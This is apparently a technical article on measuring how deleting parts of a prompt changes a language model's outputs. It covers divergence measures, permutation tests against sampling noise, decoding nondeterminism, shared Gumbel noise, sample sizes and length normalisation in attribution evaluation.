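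Agreement with marked evidence is a useful test for a citation tool, but it doesn't establish faithfulness, because a model may have produced the answer from memory. The score also has the same forced-prefix problem as re-scoring, so it can miss a sentence's influence on later tokens.

In the same experiments, Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than KL, total variation and two measures that require a distance between tokens. To explain why total variation did worse, Li and colleagues consider three tokens with probabilities 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05. Moving 0.05 from the least likely token to the second leaves the greedy choice the same, while moving 0.05 from the most likely token to the second changes it. Total variation is 0.05 in both cases.

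But Jensen–Shannon divergence does worse on this example. It is about 14 times larger for the harmless change (0.018 nats) than for the one that changes the output (0.0013 nats). Its advantage in the experiments may come from how scores add up over a response. A hundred tokens with the second change add up to 5 under total variation and 0.13 under Jensen–Shannon divergence. A single token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 contributes 0.8 under total variation and 0.37 under Jensen–Shannon divergence. One large change can therefore outweigh many small ones under Jensen–Shannon divergence, which helps if a single sentence supplied a name or a date.

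The sum can also exceed 1 bit, since it grows with the length of the response. One published example lists a score of 41.86 for the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre", but under the formula a response would need at least 42 tokens to score that high. The published scores must therefore use a different scale, so readers can't compare them with the paper's suggested threshold of 0.02 bits for "low evidence".

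### Measures that need only text

Without probabilities, the tester needs a way to tell how different two texts are. Given a distance d between texts, the energy distance compares two sets of samples:

E(P, Q) = 2 × average d(Y, Y′) − average d(Y₁, Y₂) − average d(Y′₁, Y′₂)

Y, Y₁ and Y₂ are independent outputs from the original input, and Y′, Y′₁ and Y′₂ are independent outputs from the perturbed one. The subtraction removes the variation within each set. Two answers to the complete bridge question already differ in 0.55 of their three parts on average, although nobody has deleted anything. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity function k, called a kernel, in the same way:

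MMD²(P, Q) = average k(Y₁, Y₂) + average k(Y′₁, Y′₂) − 2 × average k(Y, Y′)

If d counts how many of the three parts (phrase, year and age) differ, the energy distance is 1.28 for deleting "please" and 0.63 for deleting the opening date. If d counts only the year and the age, the values are 0 and 0.63. The choice of distance can therefore reverse the ranking, just as the choice between whole outputs and answers did. The data-processing inequality does not constrain the effect of changing d, because a new distance function can increase differences as well as reduce them.

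Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, but it doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Changing "Sure" to "Certainly" takes eight character edits, while changing the year to 1913 and the age to 88 takes only four. Li and colleagues make the same objection, noting that "Paris" is closer in spelling to "Party" than to "Lyon". They add that counting token edits instead doesn't help, because every substitution then counts equally.

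Embedding similarity, used directly or inside an energy distance, is better at recognising paraphrases. But two sentences that differ only in a date may have nearly the same embedding, even if the question was about the date.

Entailment suits specific claims better, because a model trained to detect contradictions should flag the changed date. The WikiBio experiment suggested that it works less well when a text omits the claim. The tester can also use entailment to group outputs by meaning and then compute total variation between the group frequencies.

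| Measure | Range | What it leaves out | Possible from text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 0 to infinity | outputs that only the perturbed input can produce | only for outcomes with few values |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0 to 0.69 nats | how similar two different outputs are | only for outcomes with few values |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | how similar two different outputs are | only for outcomes with few values |
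| Hellinger | 0 to 1 | how similar two different outputs are | only for outcomes with few values |
| Energy distance, MMD | from 0, with a limit set by d or k | whatever d or k leaves out | yes |
| Embedding similarity (cosine) | −1 to 1 | details that barely affect the vector | yes, with an embedding model |
| Entailment | 0 to 1 | wording and style | yes, with an entailment model |
| Edit distance | 0 to the length of the longer text | meaning | yes |

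### Signed changes in success

None of the measures so far shows whether a deletion made a particular answer more or less likely. Suppose a model answers "70" with probability 0.50, "88" with 0.40 and "69" with 0.10, and a tester tries three deletions.

| Deleted feature | "70" | "88" | "69" | KL(P‖Q) | Change in "70" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0 |
| d | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | +0.30 |
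| e | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.22 | −0.30 |

Feature e supports the answer "70", feature d opposes it, and feature c only affects which wrong answer appears. KL ranks c first and doesn't distinguish d from e. A deletion test based on KL would therefore penalize an attribution of "70" that correctly gives d a negative score and so ranks it last.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, make this case against KL for steps in a model's reasoning. They measure a step's importance by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches a chosen outcome when it continues from prefix s. The advantage of a step is then

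A(step) = V(prefix with the step) − V(prefix without it)

The outcome can be the correct answer or the model's original answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) had instead used the KL divergence between the answer distributions before and after a step. Du and colleagues object that KL doesn't show whether a step moves the model towards the answer, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it, as with feature c. They argue from the definitions and don't test the two measures against each other.

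Their experiments with the signed measure used 180 mathematics questions from six collections. They generated ten responses to each question with three Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each reasoning step, they sampled 50 continuations and counted how many reached the original answer. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability of reaching that answer by more than 0.1. In a test set of responses from the smallest model, only 1.8% of the steps met this standard.

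Steps that read alike could have very different effects. In one response to a geometry problem, a sentence proposing to recheck the problem setup left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while a later sentence proposing to recheck a point's coordinates raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to rate each step's importance from the text alone did badly at identifying the steps with large effects. The best scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements, so these ratings are a poor substitute for measuring the effects.

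A step can be necessary and still have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that is certain to solve a logic problem from any point in its reasoning. A step that works out part of the expression may be logically required, but it has no advantage because the model would have worked it out anyway. They saw a related effect when they added a hint about the answer to each of 100 questions on moral dilemmas. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, because the hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began.

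For an outcome with two values, total variation is the absolute value of the change in either value's probability. Deleting the opening date changes the probability of "70" by −0.392, so the total variation between answers is 0.392. The sign is useful for a single prompt, but averaging signed changes over prompts can hide real effects. A feature that raises the success rate by 0.3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half has an average effect of zero. To measure how much the model relies on the feature, a tester should take absolute values before averaging.

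### Matching the measure to the question

Any of the divergences can replace the drop in probability in the formula for AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. The tester computes the divergence between the original distribution and the distribution after each removal, then averages. The best choice depends on the question:

- **Does the model use this input to reach its answer?** Compare outcomes and report the signed change in the probability of the answer. If there are several possible answers and the direction doesn't matter, use total variation.
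- **Could this input affect anything at all?** Estimate KL between whole outputs with the method of Amini and colleagues. A value near zero rules out a large effect on any outcome. If the decoder truncates, use total variation instead.
- **Which words of a given response depend on this sentence?** Compare next-step distributions along the stored response with Jensen–Shannon divergence.
- **Does a summary or an open-ended answer still say the same thing?** Use entailment for specific claims and an energy distance over embeddings for the general content.

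A tester who reports a KL divergence should also state its direction and the decoder settings.

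## How can a real effect be told from sampling noise?

A generator samples its output, so an answer that changes after a deletion might have changed anyway. The tester therefore needs to know the noise floor, which is how much outputs differ across runs on the same input.

Suppose a model asked about the bridge's age answers "70" 90% of the time and "88" otherwise. If a tester generates two sets of ten answers from the same prompt, the share of "70" differs between them by 0.10 on average. This difference is the total variation between the two sets, so deleting an irrelevant sentence would also give a total variation of about 0.10. With 100 answers in each set, this noise floor falls to about 0.03. Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove it, because total variation is never negative and so chance differences can't cancel the way signed changes can.

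### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the effect of a perturbation with the noise floor. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, needs only the text of the outputs:

1. Generate k outputs from the original prompt and k from the perturbed prompt.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of original outputs, then the similarity of every original output to every perturbed one. The researchers use the cosine between embeddings.
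3. Measure how far apart these two collections of similarities are. The researchers use Jensen–Shannon divergence and call the result the effect size.
4. Pool all 2k outputs, randomly label half of them "original" and the rest "perturbed", and recompute the effect size. Repeat this B times.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an effect size at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

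If the perturbation has no effect, the labels on the outputs are arbitrary, and the real labelling should separate the outputs no better than a random one typically does. A small p-value means that few random labellings separate them as well as the real one does. Shuffling the labels reuses the same outputs, so it requires no further runs of the model.

In the bridge example, suppose the similarity is 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Two answers to the complete prompt agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If deleting the opening date lowers the probability of "70" from 0.9 to 0.5, an original and a perturbed answer agree only 50% of the time. The test is meant to show whether a gap like this could be due to chance. Three outputs per prompt are too few for that, because there are only 20 ways to split six outputs into two groups of three, so the exact p-value can't fall below 1/20.

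An earlier version of the method, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), shuffled the similarities instead of the outputs. Each output appears in many pairs, so the similarities are correlated, and shuffling them treats one unusual output as many separate pieces of evidence. The 2025 version corrects this.

### What the case studies found

In their main case study, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected medical roles to leave the answers much the same and other roles to change them. The table shows effect sizes for two models, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05.

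| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32* | 0.24 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* |
| Reviewer for a machine-learning conference | 0.28* | 0.28* |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33* |

None of the eight results for medical roles is significant, while five of the eight for other roles are. The medical roles still have effect sizes of around 0.2, so an effect size means little unless it is compared with a noise floor.

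Smaller models did not follow this pattern. For Gemma-2-9B, the only roles with significant effects were three medical ones. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust. However, Phi-3-mini had no significant results, and the test can't show whether the roles left its answers unchanged or its answers varied too much for a change to stand out.

In a second case study, the prompts described a patient and asked for advice under British guidelines on heart disease. Some changes to the description, such as a different cholesterol level, should affect the advice, while others, such as a new name, should not. The researchers measured how often the test detected each kind of change. Phi-3 had the highest detection rate for relevant changes when they accepted detections for 1% of the irrelevant ones, and Mistral-7B had the highest rate when they accepted 5%.

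A model may really give different advice to people with different names, so detecting a difference after changing the name in a prompt is not necessarily a mistake. To find the test's false positive rate, a tester should run it on two sets of outputs from the same prompt.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

Deleting words can have a real effect even when the test result is not significant, because there may be too few outputs or the measure may miss the change. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the GPT-3.5 tests with three other embedding models, all eight roles had significant effects. The effect size for "doctor" fell from 0.21 to 0.07 or less, yet its p-value dropped below 0.001. The apparent stability under medical roles therefore came partly from the original embedding model.

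Whether an effect was significant also depended on the distance used. In another comparison, three versions of the energy distance gave significant results for all eight roles, while Jensen–Shannon divergence did so for only two.

One possible reason is that step 2 never compares the perturbed outputs with each other. Suppose a model answers "70" half the time and gives one other answer the rest of the time, but always answers "70" after a deletion. Two original answers agree 50% of the time, and so do an original and a perturbed answer. The two sets of similarities look the same, so the test misses the change even though the probability of "70" has doubled. The energy distance would detect it because it includes the variation among perturbed outputs.

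Even a significant result shows only that a deletion changed the outputs, not that it changed them more than deleting random words would have.

### Why greedy decoding is not enough

Greedy decoding avoids sampling noise, but it keeps only the most probable token at each step. As the bridge example showed, it can therefore miss a large change in a token's probability and exaggerate a small one. Almost any deletion shifts the logits slightly, and a slight shift is enough to change the output wherever two tokens are nearly tied.

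Greedy decoding is not always repeatable either. As in re-scoring, rounding makes the result depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' prompts together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of addition. Hydari and Iqbal, who take this explanation from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, point out that fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only the sampling. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a 235-billion-parameter model and received 80 different outputs. The outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens.

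Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the 16-bit format bfloat16, more than 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems differed between combinations. In 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2% did. On a set of 30 competition problems, the model's accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. When Du and colleagues compared two 16-bit formats, changing only the format changed whether one model's final answer was correct on 19% of the problems.

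These changes start where the top two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top token at 32,640 steps when each text ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 320 steps in bfloat16, 45 in the more precise float16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. In another float16 run, all 62 changes occurred where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. The bfloat16 rate is about 1% per step, so if the changes were independent, a 70-token output would have an even chance of containing one.

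The effect of batching also depends on the length of the text. In one model, batching changed nothing at 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens a batch of eight changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of the steps. A 512-token prompt could therefore pass a repeatability check but fail it after 128 tokens are deleted. A single check is also weak evidence. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt in five batch settings, and only one setting changed the output, starting at token 58.

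Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic prevents nearly all of these changes, but Yuan and colleagues note that it doubles memory use and running time. *MarginGate* (2026) makes the output repeatable by rechecking only the steps with nearly tied tokens, which were 18.56% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither method helps with the more basic problem that greedy decoding tests a single path.

### Sampling with shared noise

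Shared-noise sampling keeps the full range of outputs but gives the original and the perturbed prompt the same luck. It relies on the Gumbel-max trick, a way of sampling that separates the model's probabilities from the random draws:

1. At each position of the output, draw a random number U for every token in the vocabulary, using U = −log(−log u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. These numbers follow the Gumbel distribution.
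2. Add each token's U to its log-probability and choose the token with the largest sum.
3. Store the draws and use them again, position by position, to generate an output from the perturbed prompt.

Each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it, so both outputs are ordinary samples from their own prompts and differ from independent samples only in how they are paired.

Suppose deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "70" from 0.90 to 0.88 and raises that of "88" from 0.10 to 0.12. The table shows three possible pairs of draws.

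| U for "70" | U for "88" | Original answer | Answer after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.90 | 70 | 70 |
| −0.20 | 1.90 | 70 | 88 |
| −0.20 | 2.50 | 88 | 88 |

With the original prompt, "88" is sampled if its draw exceeds the draw for "70" by more than log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. After the deletion, this threshold falls to log(0.88/0.12) = 1.99. The two answers differ only if the difference between the draws falls between these thresholds, which happens 2% of the time, and the change is always from "70" to "88". With independent draws, the answers would differ in 19.6% of pairs, nearly always by chance.

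Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used this method to examine how a text would have continued if one of its tokens had been different. They had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed the name to Maeve in the opening sentence and generated the rest again. The new story diverged from the old one after a few words when they used fresh draws, but repeated the next sentence and a half word for word before diverging when they reused the original draws. In a larger test on 2,000 prompts and two models, reusing the draws also kept the new text closer to the original.

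Their method stores the state of the random number generator at each position, which takes far less memory than storing a draw for every token. Restarting from the same seed is enough if both outputs begin at the first token. It fails if the tester supplies the beginning of the output as fixed text, because the first new token then gets the draws used for the original's first token.

If nobody stored the draws, a tester can reconstruct draws that would have produced the observed text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) sample a winning sum of logit and draw for the token that appeared, then sample lower sums for the other tokens. Subtracting the logits gives the draws. They used this method to look for side effects of model editing. After editing a model to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, they replayed the draws of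 unrelated sentences, and the new versions differed from the originals by an edit distance of about 10 to 15%.

### How many outputs does a test need?

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, explain the saving with a formula. Let R be 1 if the original answer is "70" and 0 otherwise, and let R′ be the same for the perturbed answer. Then

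Var(R − R′ with independent draws) = Var(R − R′ with shared draws) + 2 Cov(R, R′ with shared draws)

If shared draws tend to produce "70" from both prompts or from neither, the covariance is positive and the difference varies less. For the change from 0.90 to 0.88, the variances are:

- independent draws: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1956
- shared draws: 0.02 − 0.02² = 0.0196

The standard error of the average difference over n pairs is the square root of (variance / n). For the effect of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, n must be 4 × variance / 0.02². That gives about 1,960 pairs with independent draws and 196 with shared ones. Detecting larger effects takes far fewer pairs, and shared draws then save less.

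| Probability of "70" | Pairs with independent draws | Pairs with shared draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.88 | 1,960 | 196 |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 100 | 36 |
| 0.90 to 0.50 | 9 | 6 |

These figures are minimums. If the true effect equals two standard errors, a test at the 5% level detects it only about half the time, and raising that to 80% takes about twice as many pairs. The normal approximation is also poor when few pairs change. Of 196 pairs with shared draws, only about four would change from "70" to "88". Four changes in the same direction have a two-sided p-value of 0.125, since by chance each was equally likely to go either way. Six such changes would be significant, but getting six takes about 300 pairs on average.

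Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared models instead of prompts, but the same formula applies. On multiple-choice questions in computer science, they needed 40% fewer samples with shared draws to estimate the difference in accuracy between two Llama models to the same precision. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones. Deleting one sentence from a long prompt should often leave the next-token distributions similar, and shared draws help most when those distributions are similar.

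### Limits of shared noise

How the tester pairs the outputs affects claims about a single output, but not the average effect. The second row of the table of draws doesn't show that the model would have answered "88" without the sentence, because, as Ravfogel and colleagues stress, a model's probabilities do not determine such facts. Different sampling procedures can produce the same distribution for every prompt but differ in which outputs would have changed. The Gumbel-max trick assumes one such procedure, so a tester can use it to estimate that the deletion lowers the probability of "70" by 0.02, but not to prove that the deletion changed a particular answer.

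Sharing noise between outputs can also change measures that depend on how the outputs are paired. In one of Corvelo Benz and colleagues' examples, ranking three models by how often each beat the others gave different results with shared and independent random draws. The permutation test of Rauba and colleagues assumes independent outputs, so a tester should not apply it unchanged to outputs with shared noise. For a yes-or-no outcome, the tester can instead count the pairs that changed in each direction.

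Shared draws also lose their alignment when positions shift. If the perturbed output begins with an extra word, every later word gets the draws meant for a different position, and the pair behaves much like two independent samples. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to write improved versions of student essays that stay close to the originals. It replays the draws position by position and switches to fresh ones when the new text becomes longer than the old. Losing alignment doesn't bias the average effect, but it reduces the saving, so the factor of ten in the example is unlikely to hold for long answers. The method also requires control over the sampler, which commercial services rarely offer.

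### Error bars for a deletion curve

A deletion curve for a generator has sampling noise at every point. Suppose a tester removes five sentences one at a time and generates 50 answers before the first removal and after each one. The estimated probability of "70" is 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Each estimate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/50), which is 0.07 for the second point.

The area under the curve is a weighted sum of the points. By the trapezoid rule, the weights w are 0.1 for the two end points and 0.2 for the others. If the points are independent, the area's standard error is

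√( Σ w² p(1 − p) / 50 ) = 0.025

The area is therefore 0.32, plus or minus 0.05 (two standard errors). This estimate is more precise than most of the individual points because their errors partly cancel. If another attribution gives an area of 0.35 with the same precision, the tester can't tell which attribution is better.

Every drop in the AOPC is measured from the same starting value, so if the 50 answers to the complete prompt happen to include too many "70"s, all the drops look too large. In this example, the starting value accounts for about three quarters of the AOPC's variance. Generating 200 answers to the complete prompt instead of 50 cuts the standard error from 0.041 to 0.028.

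For measures without a simple formula for sampling error, such as an energy distance, the tester can use the bootstrap. The tester resamples the outputs already generated at each stage, with replacement, then recomputes the whole curve, and repeats this many times. A curve of distances should also show the noise floor, which the tester can estimate from a second set of outputs from the complete prompt.

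Most studies average curves over many prompts, and prompts also differ from each other, so the bootstrap should resample whole prompts. For a fixed total number of outputs, sampling a few outputs for each of many prompts gives a more precise average than sampling many outputs for each of a few prompts, although the individual curves are noisier.

### Many tests and their total cost

If a tester runs independent tests at the 5% level on 20 sentences that have no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues suggest, divides the level by the number of tests, so each sentence needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. Under their sample-size formula, the tester then needs about 1.9 times as many outputs per sentence to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The permutation test also needs at least 399 shuffles, because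 with fewer its p-value can't get that low.

The correction would leave far fewer significant results in their own case study, which covered nine models and eight roles. Of the 72 results, 18 had a p-value below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about four. A Bonferroni correction for all 72 tests requires a p-value below 0.0007, and at most two results could meet it, the comedian role for GPT-4 and for Llama-3.1-8B. Bonferroni is strict, and the researchers allow for milder corrections. A tester who only wants to compare two attributions can avoid most of the problem by choosing one summary measure in advance, such as the area under the curve, and testing only that.

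The number of outputs for a full study is

features × perturbation levels × samples per level × prompts

Testing 100 prompts of 20 sentences each, with three perturbations per sentence and 50 samples per perturbation, requires 300,000 outputs, or 60 million tokens if each output has 200. Generating these outputs accounts for nearly all the cost. Comparing their meanings adds little, since Rauba and colleagues list embedding prices of 2 to 13 cents per million tokens.

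The number of samples needed depends most on the smallest effect worth detecting, because halving that effect roughly quadruples the number. A tester who can draw only a limited number of samples can start with a few outputs per sentence, which is enough to find a drop from 0.90 to 0.50, and then use the rest on the sentences whose effects are still unclear. The final test should use fresh outputs, because a sentence that stood out in the first round may have done so by chance.

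## How should outputs of different lengths be compared?

In re-scoring, the original and perturbed scores cover the same tokens, so length is fixed within an example. Length still varies between examples, so averaging over many prompts may mean combining a 10-token answer with a 200-token one. In re-generation, the new output can also be longer or shorter than the original, and sometimes this change in length is the main effect of the deletion.

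### Sums and averages

Suppose deleting a sentence lowers the log-probability of one decisive token, such as a year, by 2.2 nats and leaves the other tokens' log-probabilities unchanged. The summed drop is 2.2 nats at any answer length, but the average drop per token is 0.22 in a 10-token answer and 0.011 in a 200-token answer, where it is easy to overlook.

Sums have the opposite weakness, because small changes add up over a long output. If a deletion lowers every token's log-probability by only 0.05 nats, the total drop is 0.5 nats for a 10-token answer and 10 nats for a 200-token answer. One long answer with no decisive change can then outweigh four short answers that each contain one.

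Dividing by output length, as MExGen's averaged score does, doesn't change the ranking of input parts for a single output, but it matters when the tester combines outputs. If a 10-token and a 200-token answer each lose 2.2 nats, pooling tokens (dividing the total drop by the total number of tokens) gives 0.021, while averaging over outputs (taking the mean of the two per-token drops) gives 0.116. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* distinguishes the same two averages for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is. It recommends pooling tokens for mathematics and code, and averaging over outputs for stories. In a deletion test each prompt is one trial, which favours averaging over outputs.

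Recent evaluations differ on this choice. Liang and colleagues sum the log-probabilities of the whole response. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, study models that reason about images, and they use the exponential of the average log-probability over the whole reasoning text. Both groups then rescale each deletion curve so that it runs from 1 for the full input to 0 for the fully masked one:

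rescaled score = (S(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − S(masked)) / (S(x) − S(masked))

If S is a log-probability, dividing it by length scales the numerator and denominator of this fraction equally, so sums and averages give the same curve, and every prompt counts equally. But if the input hardly affects the output, the denominator is close to zero and tiny changes look large. Rescaling also doesn't stop the many tokens in a long output from diluting the effect of an important one. If 199 tokens lose 0.05 nats each and the decisive token loses 2.2, that token accounts for only 18% of the curve's total fall.

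Averaging can also introduce a bias. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and school mathematics, and fitted straight lines to its uncertainty against output length. Uncertainty based on the summed log-probability rose with length, while two averaged measures fell. They correct for this by subtracting the fitted line, but for mathematics, where longer solutions were more often wrong, they keep the part of the trend that reflects quality. They measured uncertainty about an output, whereas a deletion test measures the change between two scores for the same tokens, so some of the bias should cancel. Plotting the drops against output length would show how much is left.

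Other work on uncertainty gives no general rule for handling length. The measure in *UMAS* (2026), for teams of language models, worked better with summed log-probabilities than with per-token ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers. It also notes that normalised values are no longer the probabilities with which the model samples its answers. For the same reason, a drop divided by each output's length no longer averages to KL(P‖Q).

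### Scoring one statement or word

A tester can avoid much of the dilution by scoring one statement at a time, as ContextCite's evaluation did. But a very short target needs a clear end. If a tokeniser splits "17" into two digits, the probability of writing "1" includes every case in which the model goes on to write "17". *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, therefore multiplies the probability of writing a number by the probability that the model stops straight after it.

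The same problem occurs inside words. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studies why speech translation models choose a masculine or a feminine word. In one Italian example, the model wrote "studentessa" (a female student), which consists of the tokens "studente" and "ssa". Multiplying token probabilities gave 0.899 for "studentessa" but 0.908 for the masculine "studente", which the model had not chosen. When the researchers included the probability that the word ends after "studente", the masculine form's score fell to 0.004. Such reversals were rare, with fewer than ten in the data. Using length normalisation instead gave significantly worse explanations for French.

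### Selecting the tokens that depend on the input

Instead of choosing a statement by hand, a tester can select the tokens that respond to the input. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, do this for models that answer questions about images. For each token aₜ of the stored answer, they compare its log-probability given the image I with its log-probability given a fully blurred copy Ĩ:

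LLRₜ = log p(aₜ | I, Q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) − log p(aₜ | Ĩ, Q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here Q is the question. The new score is the summed log-probability of the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold, except the first token of the answer. In "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci", blurring hardly affects "was", "by" or the later pieces of the painter's name, since the model can predict them from the preceding text.

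Xing and colleagues also use the blurred image as the empty input in the deletion and insertion tests, and they rescale both curves between the blurred image's score and the original image's score. They compared their selection rule with two alternatives on LLaVA-1.5, using three sets of questions. A smaller area under the deletion curve is better, as is a larger area under the insertion curve.

| Tokens scored | MMVP, deletion / insertion | MMStar, deletion / insertion | CV-Bench, deletion / insertion |
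|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the ratio | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.292 / 0.953 | 0.402 / 0.965 |
| Whole sentence | 0.403 / 0.784 | 0.286 / 0.906 | 0.409 / 0.967 |
| Keywords from a tagging tool | 0.367 / 0.809 | 0.302 / 0.931 | 0.402 / 0.899 |

Selection beat the whole sentence on four of the six measures and lost narrowly on the other two. The gains are modest, perhaps because the answers are short. The full method also beat established heat-map methods on every model and data set, but part of that lead comes from searching directly for heat maps with good deletion and insertion scores.

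These results cover only answers that clearly depend on the image. Xing and colleagues excluded the others because a heat map has little to explain when blurring the image leaves the answer's probability unchanged. They kept 35% of the MMVP questions, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench. This filter also avoids the near-zero denominators that make rescaling unreliable.

The selection rule can leave out tokens that matter. The researchers drop the first token because it often sets the structure of the sentence, but in a reply to a yes-or-no question that token may be the answer. The rule also excludes tokens that become more likely when the image is blurred. Because it keeps the forced prefix, it would select "1931" but probably not "70" in the bridge example.

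For text, *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) had already proposed selecting the generated tokens that depend on context before attributing them. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) applies this idea to answers written from retrieved documents. It selects tokens using the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the documents, which also detects tokens whose probability rises.

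Selection appears to matter more in long reasoning texts. In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026), which used geometry problems with diagrams, 3.2% of about 1.05 million reasoning tokens accounted for 74.1% of the total dependence on the image. On average, these tokens depended on the image about 88 times as much as the rest. The researchers picked the tokens using the same estimates they then summed, which exaggerates the concentration somewhat, but *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) also found that only a small share of tokens depended strongly on the image. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) reports that this dependence falls sharply as a model generates more tokens, so an average over the whole text shrinks further as the text gets longer.

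For a fair comparison, the tester should select the tokens once, using the fully masked input, and score every attribution on those tokens.

### Aligning a new output with the old one

When the model writes a new output, its tokens may no longer line up with the original ones. Suppose the answer changes from "The bridge opened in 1931" to "Well, the bridge opened in 1931". A position-by-position comparison would count all five original words as changed, although aligning the two answers first would show that only "Well" was inserted.

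Speech recognition has long used such an alignment in the word error rate:

WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the reference

Inserting "Well" gives a WER of 20, and so does changing 1931 to 1913. Alignment therefore accounts for shifts in word position but doesn't measure how much each change matters.

*SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) adapts the deletion test to speech-to-text models. An earlier test added noise to the sound features that mattered for one word and checked that only this word changed. That doesn't work for a model that generates each word from the previous ones, because one wrong word can alter the rest. *SPES* instead combines the importance scores for the whole sentence, removes the highest-scoring parts of the sound in steps of 5%, and has the model generate a new sentence after each step. It scores transcripts by WER and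 translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. If the explanation is good, errors rise quickly, so the area under the score curve should be large for WER and small for BLEU.

| Explanation method | English transcripts, WER area | German translations, BLEU area | Spanish translations, BLEU area |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPES | 92.54 | 2.34 | 2.45 |
| SPES with probability differences | 87.44 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
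| Single features | 71.39 | 8.79 | 9.03 |
| Bubble Noise | 65.02 | 10.85 | 13.01 |

SPES measures the effect of each perturbation on a token by the KL divergence between next-token distributions. Replacing this divergence with the change in the token's own probability hurt the results more than any other change tested. SPES's lead over Bubble Noise is partly due to more computation, since it used 20,000 perturbations of the sound and Bubble Noise used 1,000, but SPES also did better when both used 1,000.

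Extra words can push WER above 100, so the researchers capped it there to stop long invented passages from dominating the results. After capping, an empty transcript and a long invented one can both score 100. The test also measures how much accuracy the model loses, rather than how much its output changes. A test of what an output depends on should use the model's original output as the reference, even if it contains mistakes.

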